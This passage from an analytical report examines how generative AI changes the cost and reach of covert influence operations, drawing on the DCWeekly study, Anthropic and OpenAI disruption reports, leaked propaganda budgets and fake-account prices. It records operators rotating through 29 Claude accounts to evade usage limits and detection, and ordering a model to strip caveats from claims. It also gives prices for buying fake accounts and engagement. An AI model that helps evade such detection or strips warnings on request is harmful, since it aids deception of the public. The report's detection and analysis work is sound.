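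Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects. But the measure scores each article separately. A site with a thousand articles on a thousand subjects would score zero if each article kept to its subject, and a model that adds background while rewriting would raise the score without introducing any new subjects.

The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, DCWeekly relied on a few very partisan sites. Afterwards it took most of its stories from Fox News and from Russian state media, some of which the model had to translate. A classifier also scored articles from June and October between 0 and 1. The score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the scores for guns and crime both increased even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39, even though the site posed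 as American.

The researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site adopted AI and ten from after, and showed them to 880 US adults. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance. Readers rated the website about equally credible whichever period's articles they read, with a gap of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

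This agrees with the earlier finding by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues that GPT-3 could nearly match real propaganda. However, the comparison used only ten articles from each period, and the published margins of error account for differences between readers but not for chance in which articles were drawn. Both sets also began as articles from other outlets, so the survey shows that AI rewriting did little or no damage to their persuasiveness, but not whether a model could have written them from scratch.

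### What DCWeekly got from AI

AI could save DCWeekly almost no writing time, because the site had been pasting other people's articles, which takes seconds. Rewriting them with a model added a small expense. Even at GPT-4's 2023 price, generating 175 articles a day at 1,000 tokens each would have cost about $10 a day.

That money bought the operators text that looked original, so searching for a phrase from an article no longer led to the source. They could also choose the slant. Notes that the model left in some articles mention instructions to favour Republicans and Donald Trump, and to take a cynical tone about NATO and the US government.

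Rewriting articles to add a slant may explain part of the rise in volume, because the site's operators could start from almost any article instead of only those that already said roughly what they wanted. They also had the model score candidate articles for importance, and presumably published the high-scoring ones. An article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75.

But ordinary automation could have done much of this, since a simple program can copy 175 articles a day without a language model. The operators may have been rebuilding the site during the two-month slowdown before the switch, or their staff or funding may have changed. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes. They also don't know what the site cost to run before or after the switch, so nobody can calculate a saving per article from the 2.4-fold rise.

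Most of the extra articles were also filler. They made DCWeekly look like a busy newsroom so that it could pass off more than a dozen carefully made false stories as news, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The study measured the site's total output, but did not measure how much work the false stories took or determine whether AI helped make them.

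Cheap filler also makes it easier to replace a site that investigators expose. In the months after the BBC's report, several new sites appeared that posed as local newspapers in other American cities and used the same methods. DCWeekly was one part of a larger operation, usually called Storm-1516, which could continue without it.

### One person and 300 false stories

The most detailed recent cases come from an AI company's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators can see what operators ask Claude for, but they depend on public posts and outside researchers to learn what happens to the content afterward.

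They rate how far each operation spread on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own accounts, or it spreads to other communities on a single platform.
3. It spreads to other communities on several platforms.
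4. Mainstream media outside those platforms carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

The scale tracks where a story goes. It doesn't measure how many people believe it, or how much AI contributed.

The smallest team was one person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh. They wrote a program that used Claude to generate 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions per run, and ran it about a hundred times. That produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali, which other software turned into audio and video. A second program could schedule the videos on YouTube months ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and portrayed its opponents as foreign agents. Anthropic found no sign that the party directed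 or paid for the work.

The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters who couldn't read well, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The fabrications didn't need to be very convincing, since the audience already sympathised and had few ways to check them. Getting access to the model took more effort than writing, because the operator had to rotate through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection. Matching videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. It still put the operation in Category Three, although Category Two seems to fit that evidence better.

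Anthropic traced a much more prolific network of about 70 invented news outlets to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each outlet had its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts added comments. That volume was not new, since DCWeekly alone would have published as many articles in about seven weeks at its 2023 pace. But a single Claude account could now rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for readers in the United States, Brazil, France or the Democratic Republic of Congo.

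The agency kept its costs down by running everything on shared hosting, which also made it easy to tell that the sites were related. Their web addresses were all registered within the same ten weeks. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Most of the content drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

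### When AI builds the machinery

In the Malaysian case, much of Claude's work was programming. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build much of the software for an election-manipulation platform it was selling access to. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, each with a routine to make it look established before use. It also combined census data with millions of voter records to plan messages on race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, republished rewritten stories, and the company prepared dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician.

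Here AI mainly reduced fixed costs, because the company needed fewer programmers to build the platform.

The platform's reach is hard to establish. Its dashboards showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but those were the company's own figures, and the platform's accounts existed to inflate such numbers. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up the content, and it rated the operation Category Two. The company behind the platform also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

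Several people working for Russian state media could distribute their work easily because their employers already had audiences. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and polling into Russian-language articles, and amplified false claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's 2025 election. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Latin America, and an employee of a state broadcaster produced captions and voiceover scripts for live television. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, one user told it to remove the caveats.

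Anthropic matched some of this output to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and at least one script that aired. It does not know what share of the outlets' work went through Claude. It says the output would normally require a whole team of trained editorial staff, but it does not compare these writers with colleagues who worked without AI, so it has not measured how much AI helped them.

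### Salaried researchers and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that relied much more on people. The first was a Russian operation in Latin America, aimed mostly at damaging Ukraine's reputation. Its centrepiece was the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026), the operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire local researchers and paid them salaries. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

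The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

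One of the campaign's most successful fabrications was probably also one of the simplest. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima from a fake education-office address, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. A Spanish speaker could write such an email in a few minutes, so AI can't have saved much time. The harder part was knowing that Bandera's name would cause trouble between Poles and Ukrainians.

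OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. It also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They were misleading their superiors as well as their targets, and AI made both kinds of fabrication easier to produce.

The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors as seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Some placements were easier than others. For example, one persona posted in the community section of the site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

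Those 15 months produced fewer articles than DCWeekly published in a day, yet the articles reached Category Four. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies and rated only Category Two.

The Iranian method closely resembles that of the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented reporters were unconvincing by email. ChatGPT can help with that weakness because it writes fluent letters to editors as easily as articles. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier.

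Copying also remains popular. Three years after DCWeekly stopped copying articles, another Russian operation was still doing it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, which posed as an expert community in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed came from elsewhere online. The operators found copied articles good enough and mainly used ChatGPT for promotional posts, which they couldn't take from someone else.

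### How far the campaigns spread

The table lists the ratings from Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's October report. Anthropic gave no rating to the Russian state-media writers.

| Operation | Where the content turned up | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets, in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| About 70 invented news outlets | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
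| Malaysian election platform | Its own accounts and fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Its own media and amplifying accounts | 2 |
| Iranian social media comments | Posts with few likes or replies | 2 |
| Bangladeshi false news | Channels on three video and social media platforms | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
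| Campaign directed by officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts and local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian articles under invented bylines | About a dozen real publications | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Peruvian and Polish press | 5 |

The operations that used AI mainly to produce more content are near the top of the table, and those that placed their content with a radio station or newspaper are at the bottom. OpenAI has noticed the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

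The scale itself accounts for part of this pattern, because an operation cannot normally reach Category Four unless the media carry its content. A fake video that ten million people watched on one platform would get a lower rating than an article in a small newspaper. The ratings also rightly don't attribute the radio audience in the Central African Republic to AI, because Russia's Wagner Group founded the station in 2017.

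### New actors, larger campaigns or fewer staff?

The Bangladeshi operator is the best candidate for a new actor. One person made scripts, stories and videos that would once have taken several people, and there's no sign of a rich sponsor. The Kenyan tweets also seem to come from one person, who used the same template to promote shops.

Individuals could run fake news sites before AI. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than 100 websites about American politics, largely by copying articles. AI lets such people produce video or publish in a language they write badly, but the reports don't show how many have started for that reason.

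Advertising and technology firms are another possible source of new campaigns. They already have clients and programmers, and AI makes it easier for them to add propaganda to their services. Anthropic argues that this makes influence operations available to customers who couldn't build their own. But these customers pay the firm's price, which may not fall if the firm keeps the savings from AI as profit.

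Most of the evidence is about actors that were already operating before they adopted AI. Five of Anthropic's nine cases involved governments, state media or an established political movement, all of which had staff and a message before they used Claude. DCWeekly was also running before it adopted AI. AI seems to have increased these actors' output, the number of languages they used and the amount of planning paperwork they produced, though only the DCWeekly study measured any increase.

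Evidence that AI replaced staff is weaker still. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator used Claude to write employment contracts, score articles by the station's staff and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. This automated part of a manager's job, but the station still relied on human writers. In the Iranian opposition network, a shared AI agent impersonated a real activist in live conversations after reading about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. The network still sent its work through human correctors, managers and an approval committee.

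OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run models. The closest Anthropic's report comes to showing AI replacing staff is a surveillance case. The report says a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office. Its detailed account describes one person doing what a team could do, but doesn't document the earlier teams or what happened to them.

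In May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) quoted Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, describing operations that were "mixing the two", human work and AI. None of the operations OpenAI had disrupted used only AI content. The Bangladeshi operation has since come close, but the operations that reached real newspapers in 2026 still combined human work and AI, and people did much of the work that made them credible.

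### The campaigns that companies caught

A company had to notice each of these operations and then decide to write about it. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse. Nine cases chosen this way can show that one person can produce 300 false stories, but not how common such people are or whether their numbers are growing.

The filters distort the reach figures in both directions. Companies have reason to publish striking cases, which makes the average operation look more effective than it is. They also try to stop operations early, and Anthropic reports that it disrupted some before they could build an audience. A low rating for one of those operations is weak evidence of how far its content would have spread.

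Careless operators are also easier to catch. Some of the Iranian state employees named their institutions and job titles in their conversations with Claude, and the 70 outlets shared hosting. DCWeekly's operators left the model's notes in published articles, which confirmed to Wack and colleagues that the site used AI and when it started. The researchers could study the site's archive only because investigators had already found the site, after some of its stories had spread widely.

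Each company sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier and also made videos with other companies' tools. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban. An operator who runs an open model on private equipment leaves no record with either company. If that operator also reads the drafts before publishing, the text may contain no sign of AI.

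## How much of a campaign's budget goes on making content?

AI companies can see what an operator asks a model to do, but they can rarely see how much the operator spends. Leaked financial records and court papers show some of this spending.

An influence operation pays for content such as text, images, audio and video. It also needs accounts, phone numbers to get those accounts past identity checks, and web addresses and servers for any sites it runs. It pays for advertisements, influencers or journalists to reach people. Somebody has to choose the targets, manage the staff and report to whoever is funding the operation. When a platform removes accounts or blocks a site, the operator has to buy replacements.

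Generative AI has mainly cut the first of these costs. If content takes up a share *s* of the budget and AI cuts its cost by a fraction *r*, then

saving on the whole budget = *s* × *r*

Musser estimates that *r*, the fraction of content costs saved, is up to 70% for a highly reliable model writing short posts. If content is 20% of the budget, that cuts the campaign's total cost by up to 14%, and even free content would cut it by only 20%. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where speeding up one part of a program can save at most the time that part took.

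Most operators would probably spend the saving instead of returning it. The same budget then buys 1/(1 − *s* × *r*) times as much of the same campaign.

| Content's share of the budget | Saving if AI cuts content costs by 70% | Extra campaign for the same money | Saving if content is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% | 170% | 90% |

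Each saving on content also leaves less to save next time. In the 20% case, content falls to 7% of the smaller budget, so a further breakthrough in text generation could cut that budget by at most 7%. The size of these savings depends almost entirely on *s*, which no public budget for a real operation gives.

### What the Internet Research Agency spent

The IRA's reported $10 million budget for 2014 gives only an upper limit on *s*. If all of the half set aside for cash payments went on salaries and every employee only wrote, *s* would be 50% and AI would save 35%. But some of the staff must have been managers and technicians, and Musser suspects that writers earned less than their colleagues. The writers also ran the accounts they posted from, so part of their pay was a distribution cost. If three-fifths of the cash paid for writing, *s* would be 30% and the saving 21%.

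In a 2018 criminal complaint against Elena Khusyaynova, the chief accountant of the wider operation that included the IRA, US prosecutors put the operation's proposed budget at more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018. Only part of that was aimed at Americans. Prosecutors listed American expenses that included payments to activists, social media advertisements, domain names and proxy servers, all of which are ways to reach people or to hide who is behind the operation.

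### $750,000 a month

The best-documented budget belongs to Africa Politology, a Russian network whose staff call it "the Company". Its leaders used to work for Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner Group, and Russia's foreign intelligence service took it over after his death in 2023. An anonymous source sent 1,431 pages of its documents to the newspaper The Continent. Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in *Propaganda Machine*, report a budget of nearly $7.3 million for January to October 2024, or about $750,000 a month. (IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) converts the same 660 million roubles to $8.6 million, apparently at a later exchange rate.)

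Getting articles published often cost the Company more than $300,000 a month, about 40% of its total spending. In August 2024 it recorded spending $340,000 on 516 articles, posts and videos, an average of $659 each, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026). IStories reports fees of $220 to $800 per article for African outlets, while Peruchon and colleagues found payments of up to $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya.

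The accounts don't separate writing from placement, but writing may be a small part of the total, judging by two other prices. Russian employers paid Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, $50 an article, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. The Chinese content service that Williams and colleagues priced charged about $15. At those rates, writing would be between 2% and 8% of the $659. Even if all 516 items had cost $50 each to write, getting them written for free would have saved the Company about $26,000, or 3% of an average month's budget.

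All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) reports that the other 60% of the budget paid for things like opinion polls, lobbying, draft laws, paid demonstrations, graffiti artists, promotion on Telegram, and Facebook accounts bought with made-to-order names. A pro-Trump motorcycle rally in the Central African Republic and several similar events cost about $57,000 in February 2024, including some of the press coverage. The Company's staff must have written some content too, but the published figures don't show how much of their pay was for that work. If that work took a fifth of this remaining money, *s* would be about 15% and AI would save the Company about 11%. That share is a guess, and staff may already have been using AI in 2024, in which case these figures include part of the saving.

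One of the Company's proudest successes needed hardly any content. Before Namibia's 2024 election, it forged a letter from a British member of Parliament to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, saying that Britain was secretly financing a Namibian opposition party. Britain's high commissioner went on national television to deny it. A person could write such a letter in an afternoon without AI, so using it would have saved a few hours' pay.

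### Were the invoices real?

The placement costs in the Company's records from Argentina look doubtful. The records list $283,000 for about 250 articles in more than 20 outlets between June and October 2024, or $1,132 an article. But the Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that most of the outlets told journalists they had received no money. Two people admitted to openDemocracy that they had taken payment, but said it was far less than the records show. The intermediary who approached them claimed to represent worried Argentine businesspeople. openDemocracy's *Fake authors, fake stories* describes how the agents supplied articles under invented bylines.

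Nobody has established where the rest of the money went. If an outlet really received $100 for an article that cost $50 to write, writing was a third of the true cost, not the 4% implied by the books. But the intelligence service still paid $1,132. Padding is part of the cost of running such a campaign, and a language model does not reduce it.

### Paying for someone else's audience

Influencers' fees are even harder to divide, because they buy the content and its audience together. Africa Confidential describes three Wagner invoices from 2022, each followed by a list of ten people and the video each had made, at $300 or $500 apiece. If the payments were monthly, the campaign may have cost $36,000 that year. Some of the videos were monologues of more than 90 minutes, which can't have taken much scripting or editing. The recorded view and follower counts ranged from a few hundred to nearly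 500,000. Wagner could have generated livelier videos with AI, but would still have had to pay people with followers to post them.

Influencers can cost far more in a national election. Gorrospe (2023), in *The power and cost of Socmed influencers in the 2022 elections*, reports a study's estimate that Ferdinand Marcos Jr. spent 351 million pesos, more than $6 million, on political influencers in his campaign for president of the Philippines. His rival Leni Robredo spent an estimated 135 million pesos. Such spending isn't necessarily deceptive, but a covert campaign that wants the same influencers has to compete with these budgets.

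Figures for spending on advertising are easier to find than figures for spending on the advertisements' content. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for the Russian presidential administration, ran the Doppelgänger campaign, which copied the websites of real newspapers. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimates that the agency paid Meta at least $338,000 for advertising in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023. That bought about 123,000 clicks, at $2.75 each. The estimate draws on 480 leaked screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had collected.

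The estimate contains no matching figure for content, but other prices give a rough range. If each of the 8,000 advertisements needed only a new short post at Musser's average of 44 cents, writing cost $3,500, or 1% of the combined bill. If each also led to a new $15 article, the share rises to 27%. The higher figure assumes that the agency never reused anything, but it reused at least its pictures. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 of its cartoons to 360 advertisements, an average of nearly five advertisements per cartoon.

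Advertising on a smaller scale can be very cheap. Rusu and Curăraru (2025), in *Disinformation Campaigns by the Kremlin and Fugitive Oligarchs on Meta and YouTube*, counted 1,505 political advertisements on Meta's platforms in Moldova over three months of 2025, most of them from the network of the fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor. They cost an estimated €45,000 in total, or about €30 each. If each advertisement also needed its own €15 article or video, content would make up a third of the combined cost.

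### What does a fake account cost?

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers for this check. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Researchers identified 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and use four at a time to build the index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, presents the method.

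These are average prices for one verification in the year to July 2025:

| By country | Price | By platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

At these prices, verifying 1,000 accounts on X, about as many as the Malaysian election platform managed, would cost around $100. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, the first vendor's price of 26 cents per attempt works out to $1.24 per verified account.

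Prices for fake Telegram accounts rose by an average of 12%, and for WhatsApp accounts by 15%, in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Users of both apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so an operation needs local numbers and has to buy them when demand is high. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a resident of another.

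A verified account can still disappear within weeks. Between September and November 2025, researchers for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts and bought engagement for them from ten vendors. They traced that engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed half of these on average, compared with 13% in the 2024 test (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Dividing the market price of an account by the share that survived gives a better idea of what a lasting one costs.

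| Platform | Price of a fake account | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | €17.88 |

Removals made accounts expensive only on VKontakte, a Russian social network. The removal rates come from accounts that vendors used to deliver likes and comments in bulk, so a less active account might last longer. It would also cost more, because a person or a program has to build up its history. Some of the accounts cost less than a verification in the Cambridge index, presumably because sellers register them wherever phone numbers are cheapest.

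### A hundred likes, a hundred comments

The NATO researchers received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views on their ordinary posts. Their report gives the cost of this engagement as €252, but it gives the same total for a separate test of advertisements. The two parts of that test cost €130 and €121, which add up to about €252, so the figure may belong to the advertisements and the price of the ordinary engagement is uncertain. It was certainly low, since €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X.

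The researchers spent the €130 on running advertisements from fake accounts they had bought, and got 206,234 views, at 63 cents per thousand, and 200 likes. The €121 bought 17,442 fake comments on the same advertisements, at less than a cent each. Instagram ended up with more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, and TikTok with none.

Fake engagement is cheap partly because it comes from bots, so no person has to see the post. A hundred purchased likes may lead a platform's software to show a post to more people, or make it look popular to those who find it. Some vendors seem to earn correspondingly little. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit estimated from cryptocurrency records that one Russia-based vendor took in $265,261 over two years, which is less than the Company often spent on articles in a single month.

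So *s* depends on how a campaign reaches its audience. Suppose an operation writes 10,000 comments by hand, at 44 cents each, and posts them from 1,000 accounts that cost 10 cents each. It spends $4,400 on content and $100 on accounts, so *s* is 98%. AI would save it more than two-thirds of the total. A campaign that buys newspaper space might save a twentieth. AI therefore saves the most money on fake-account comments, the method that got the fewest readers in the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. In the chatbot test by Chen and colleagues, *s* was only 1.4%.

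The Social Design Agency seems to have stopped paying people to write most of its comments some time ago. According to a leaked report described by VSquare, its bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, while its staff included eight "commentators". To write them all, each commentator would have had to produce about 35,000 a day. At 44 cents each, the comments would have cost $15 million, more than the IRA's entire budget for 2014. The total may be exaggerated, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a number that eight people could have written.

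### A propaganda site for $105

The published prices of demonstrations usually cover making content, which is the cheap part of a campaign. In *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), Jack Brewster described in the *Wall Street Journal* how he hired a freelance developer online and within two days had a local news site that rewrote political stories with whatever slant he chose. *It Costs Just $400 to Build an AI Disinformation Machine* (Knight, *WIRED*, 2023) describes a similar system, CounterCloud, which found articles online and wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists. Its anonymous developer did not release it on the public internet.

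Both projects show that a person with little money can now set up a steady supply of fabricated articles. Neither price includes the cost of attracting readers, keeping accounts open once platforms noticed, or paying the person in charge. At the Social Design Agency's price per click, $105 would bring a site 38 visits. The recorded price of placing one article in Argentina would pay for ten such sites.

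### When the rule understates the saving

The formula counts only AI's effect on the cost of making content. If AI also reduces other costs, the total saving is the sum of each item's share of the budget multiplied by the percentage reduction in its cost. In this invented budget, AI halves the cost of planning and management, and more varied posts mean fewer accounts need replacing.

| Item | Share of budget | Reduction with AI | Saving on the whole budget |
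|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Accounts, identity checks and hosting | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Advertisements and paid articles | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Influencers | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Targeting, management and reporting | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Replacing removed accounts | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 26% |

The saving nearly doubles, although the half of the budget that buys access to other people's audiences is unchanged. Operators do use AI for management. The Russians behind the false research centre in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the Malaysian platform automated its account maintenance. GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, appears to have gone further. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University describe AI that studies people's social media profiles,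 then runs invented personas that adapt their messages to them. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and *Axios* could not verify the documents. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told *Axios* that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such services. The formula also misses this effect, because it compares budgets of campaigns that were already affordable to somebody.

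A more basic problem is that *s* comes from campaigns designed when content was expensive. Their planners paid for a few good articles and spent the rest of the budget on getting them seen. Once content costs almost nothing, an operator can design a campaign that uses enormous amounts of it and less of everything else.

The Social Design Agency's plans for this year look like an attempt at that. Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a leaked list of eight projects. The list includes a network of false think-tank sites, with a target of 230 texts and 500 images a month, and 90 video clips a month adapted for six platforms. It also includes a "self-populating knowledge base" for Germany, essentially a copy of Wikipedia that the agency can edit, with more than 200,000 pages already in its database. At $15 a page, paid writers would have charged $3 million for 200,000 pages. Generating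 the same number of 1,000-token pages with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $100.

The $3 million is not a real saving, because the agency would never have paid it and could copy most pages from Wikipedia for nothing. The agency probably needs AI only for the falsified part, since it plans to edit just 100 articles a month. It also plans to push 200 articles a month up search rankings and to "train" six AI platforms on the edited pages, presumably so that chatbots will repeat them. If this works, the search engine or chatbot delivers the fabrication for free, and a budget that once went mostly on reaching people could shrink by far more than *s* × *r*.

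The file lists targets and claimed progress, but it gives no costs and no evidence that a chatbot has repeated anything. The agency also still uses more expensive methods. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes the agency's internal report on an operation in September 2025, when six people travelled to Paris, spent a day on reconnaissance and left pigs' heads outside mosques and cultural centres. Newspapers around the world covered the operation at no cost to the agency.

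## Does cheaper fabrication lead to more harm?

If content gets cheaper, operators will probably make more of it. The extra output does harm only if somebody sees it and it changes what they think or do. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) makes this distinction for foreign influence campaigns. Generative AI can increase their quantity and quality, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

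### More stories for the same readers

The main sceptical argument is about demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that false stories were free and plentiful before generative AI, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active people did most of the reading. They had no better access than anyone else, but they tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, so they were more likely to seek out false stories. These readers would have more stories to choose from if more were produced, but no more time to read them.

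In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people each read ten false stories a month. With 1,000 stories in circulation, the average story gets 1,000 readings. If AI raises the number of stories to 10,000 and people still read ten each, the average story gets 100. A forecast based on the number of stories would show a tenfold increase, even though people read no more of them than before.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better-quality misinformation would matter much, partly because AI can improve reliable news as well. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before people's extra reading was mostly misinformation. The range is this high because people read little misinformation. If it makes up 5% of the articles they read, a 1% increase in reliable news adds 0.95 articles per 100, and misinformation would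 have to grow by 19% to add as many. If it makes up 1%, it would have to grow by 99%.

That calculation assumes that reading a true story cancels out reading a false one. This may be reasonable for measuring what the public knows overall, but not for a false story that does immediate harm. For example, if someone sends their savings to a fake investment scheme, the accurate news they read the same morning doesn't undo the loss.

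The part of the argument about personalisation has held up least well. In 2023 language models held no direct information about individual users, which Simon, Altay and Mercier thought severely limited tailoring. AI tools can now look a person up and write to them about their own work, as the phishing experiments showed. A footnote also sets aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation. Two years later, the romance-scam trial showed that a chatbot could win a stranger's trust in a week. But a tailored message still has to reach its target, and Simon, Altay and Mercier were right that generative AI did little to reduce the cost of reaching people.

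Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

### Seventy-eight deepfakes

Cheap AI also changes little if a crude fake would have served the same purpose. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case of AI use in that year's elections that *WIRED* magazine had collected. In 39 of the 78, nobody meant to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out what he typed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

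The best-known case was a phone message in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, which told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Everybody received the same message, so an impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible for the calls $6 million, and the difference between a $1 recording and a $300 one seems unimportant compared with that fine.

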